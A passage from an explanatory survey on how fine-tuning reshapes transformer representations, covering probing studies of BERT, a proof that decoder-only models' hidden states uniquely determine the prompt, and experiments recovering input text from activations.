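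How deeply fine-tuning changed the network depended on the task. Merchant and colleagues compared each layer's representations of Wikipedia sentences before and after fine-tuning. After training on inference, even the second-to-last layer was very similar to the original (a similarity score of 0.84, where 1 is identical). Training on question answering changed the layers up to the seventh very little. Training on parsing changed the network from the fourth or fifth layer upwards.

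They then froze the lower layers to find out which changes mattered. Performance on inference dropped significantly only if they froze the last two layers. Performance on questions dropped significantly when three or fewer layers could change, and parsing got worse with even fewer layers frozen. A BERT cut down to three layers did about as well at inference as the full model, so most of that dataset must be solvable without deep processing.

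Parsing required the deepest changes, even though probes can easily read syntax from the original BERT. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building a tree takes several layers. A probe score also shows only that information is available to some degree, and probes for tree structure did better on the parsing model from about the fifth layer on. In this case, fine-tuning on parsing made the relevant information easier to read and slightly reduced the scores for coreference and relations between entities. This fits targeted storage, though the losses were small.

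Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, dispute the claim that fine-tuning is conservative. They fine-tuned BERT on six tasks, five times each, and probed the seventh layer at 30 points during training. Their probe learns a matrix $B$ so that the squared distance

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

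between the vectors of two words matches the number of links between them in the dependency tree. The score is the share of links in the tree that these distances recover.

Fine-tuning on dependency parsing or phrase-structure parsing soon raised the score and kept it high, while part-of-speech tagging lowered it substantially. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues explain that most English words have a strongly preferred tag and that neighbouring words resolve most of the doubtful cases, so a tagger hardly needs the syntax tree. Question answering and paraphrase detection lowered the score only a little. They also list semantic role labelling among the tasks that preserve syntax, but fine-tuning on it lowered the score by around 12 points at the start, and the score went on falling. A coarser measure, the rank order of the distances, stayed stable.

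The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found gains from parsing and modest losses from question answering, and the clearest case of forgetting came from part-of-speech tagging, which Merchant and colleagues did not train on. This case fits targetedness well, because the model lost information about tree structure while training on a task that mostly doesn't need it. However, parsing on the same small dataset also lowered the score before raising it, so some of the early loss may come from the disturbance of starting a new task. The researchers measured the seventh layer because it is the best for syntax in the original BERT, but fine-tuning could also have moved the information to another layer.

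Fine-tuning gives a network little opportunity to discard what it no longer needs. At the learning rate Pérez-Mayos and colleagues used, 0.00005, a weight decay coefficient of 0.01 would shrink a weight that no longer affected the loss by only 0.5% in 10,000 steps. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* that, across five tasks, fine-tuning pushed the representations of examples with different labels further apart but largely preserved their original arrangement. Sevetlidis's wide wildlife classifier likewise kept most of the detail it had started with.

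### Erased, or only harder to read

When fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging lowers a probe's score for syntax, the information may be gone or it may have become harder to extract. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case that the information remains, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They prove that in a standard decoder-only transformer, which reads from left to right, two different prompts almost never produce the same vector at the last position. If each prompt produces a different vector, that vector determines the entire prompt, so no property of the prompt is lost.

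Take two prompts $s$ and $s'$, and write $r(s;\theta)$ for the last vector when the network has weights $\theta$. The proof has three steps.

1. The squared distance $\lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$ is a real-analytic function of the weights, which is a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that it has no volume.
2. There are weights for which the two vectors differ. One can build them by making an attention head copy the first token where the prompts disagree. The function is therefore not zero everywhere, and random starting weights avoid the thin set with probability 1.
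3. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it cannot flatten the region onto a set without volume. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, step sizes between 0 and 1, and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. It also treats activations as exact real numbers. The result extends to decoder-only models fine-tuned by gradient descent, because fine-tuning only adds more steps. It doesn't cover BERT, which reads in both directions, so it leaves open what BERT loses.

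Nikolaou and colleagues also checked for collisions by comparing the last vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They found no two the same in any layer of any model they tested. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.62, and the threshold for calling them identical was 0.000001.

An algorithm called SIPIT can recover a prompt from one layer's activations, given the vectors for every position. The first vector depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then does the same for each later position, using the tokens it has already found. With a vocabulary of 128,255 tokens, a ten-token prompt takes at most about 1.3 million trials, and a search guided by gradients takes far fewer. On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds.

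This shows that the vectors for all positions together preserve the text, but not that any single vector does. SIPIT only needs each vector to identify its own token once the earlier tokens are known, so it would also work on a network whose vectors recorded nothing else. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats it as settled that a unique answer exists for GPT-2 and identifies computing that answer as the difficulty.

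Limited precision weakens the theorem further. Each of GPT-2 Small's vectors has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number. A full prompt of 1,024 tokens from its vocabulary of 50,257 can carry nearly 16,000 bits, so at that precision some prompts must share a vector. Ordinary text is far more predictable and might still fit in 12,288 bits. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no such collisions in large sets of prompts at full precision or with 8-bit activations, and a modest number with 4-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers.

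Injectivity is also a weak condition, since by the same theorem a network with random weights is injective before any training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the argument from a model's vectors to its next-token probabilities, which also almost surely identify the prompt. In the three-symbol cycle, a network might give the next 0 a probability of 0.50001 after 01 and 0.49999 after 10, and the two outputs would still count as distinct. The theorem doesn't show whether anything, including the model's own later layers, can use so small a difference.

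Badger froze each model and trained a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct the input text from a single vector, the last layer's output for the last token. For a Llama model with about a billion weights, the decoder identified 34.8% of the tokens in 16-token passages of varied web text, 11.2% in 64-token passages, and 5.3% in 512-token passages.

Badger also trained smaller transformers himself, with a vector of 512 numbers for 512 tokens. When he trained one to reproduce its input, a new decoder recovered 33.5% of the tokens from its frozen vector. When he trained one to predict the next token, a new decoder recovered 5.0%, compared with 4.7% for an untrained network. A weak decoder alone therefore does not explain the low recovery. The vector had room for much more of the text, but next-token training did little to reward storing it in readable form. Training also did not remove readable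 text, since the untrained network had hardly any.

Badger then trained the next-token model further for retrieval, which means matching a query to the passage that answers it. Afterwards, the decoder recovered 5.3% of the tokens, practically the same as before. He also tested a network that had first learned to reproduce its input, using another architecture called the masked mixer. A decoder could recover 77% of the input tokens from this network before retrieval training and only 5.5% after it. This is much more forgetting than either BERT study found, but it concerns the exact wording of long passages packed into one vector, which is probably easier to disrupt than broad grammatical categories spread over many vectors.

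Hiding the text from an attacker is harder. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) added random noise to the vectors of language models and tested whether an attacker could pick out the right prompt from a large collection. None of the 1,536 kinds of noise tested gave even moderate privacy while keeping the model's predictions moderately accurate. If models stored what they need for prediction separately from the other details that identify a prompt, we would expect some kind of noise to hide those details without harming the predictions. However, Bell tested only Gaussian noise, and picking a prompt from a list takes far less information than reconstructing it.
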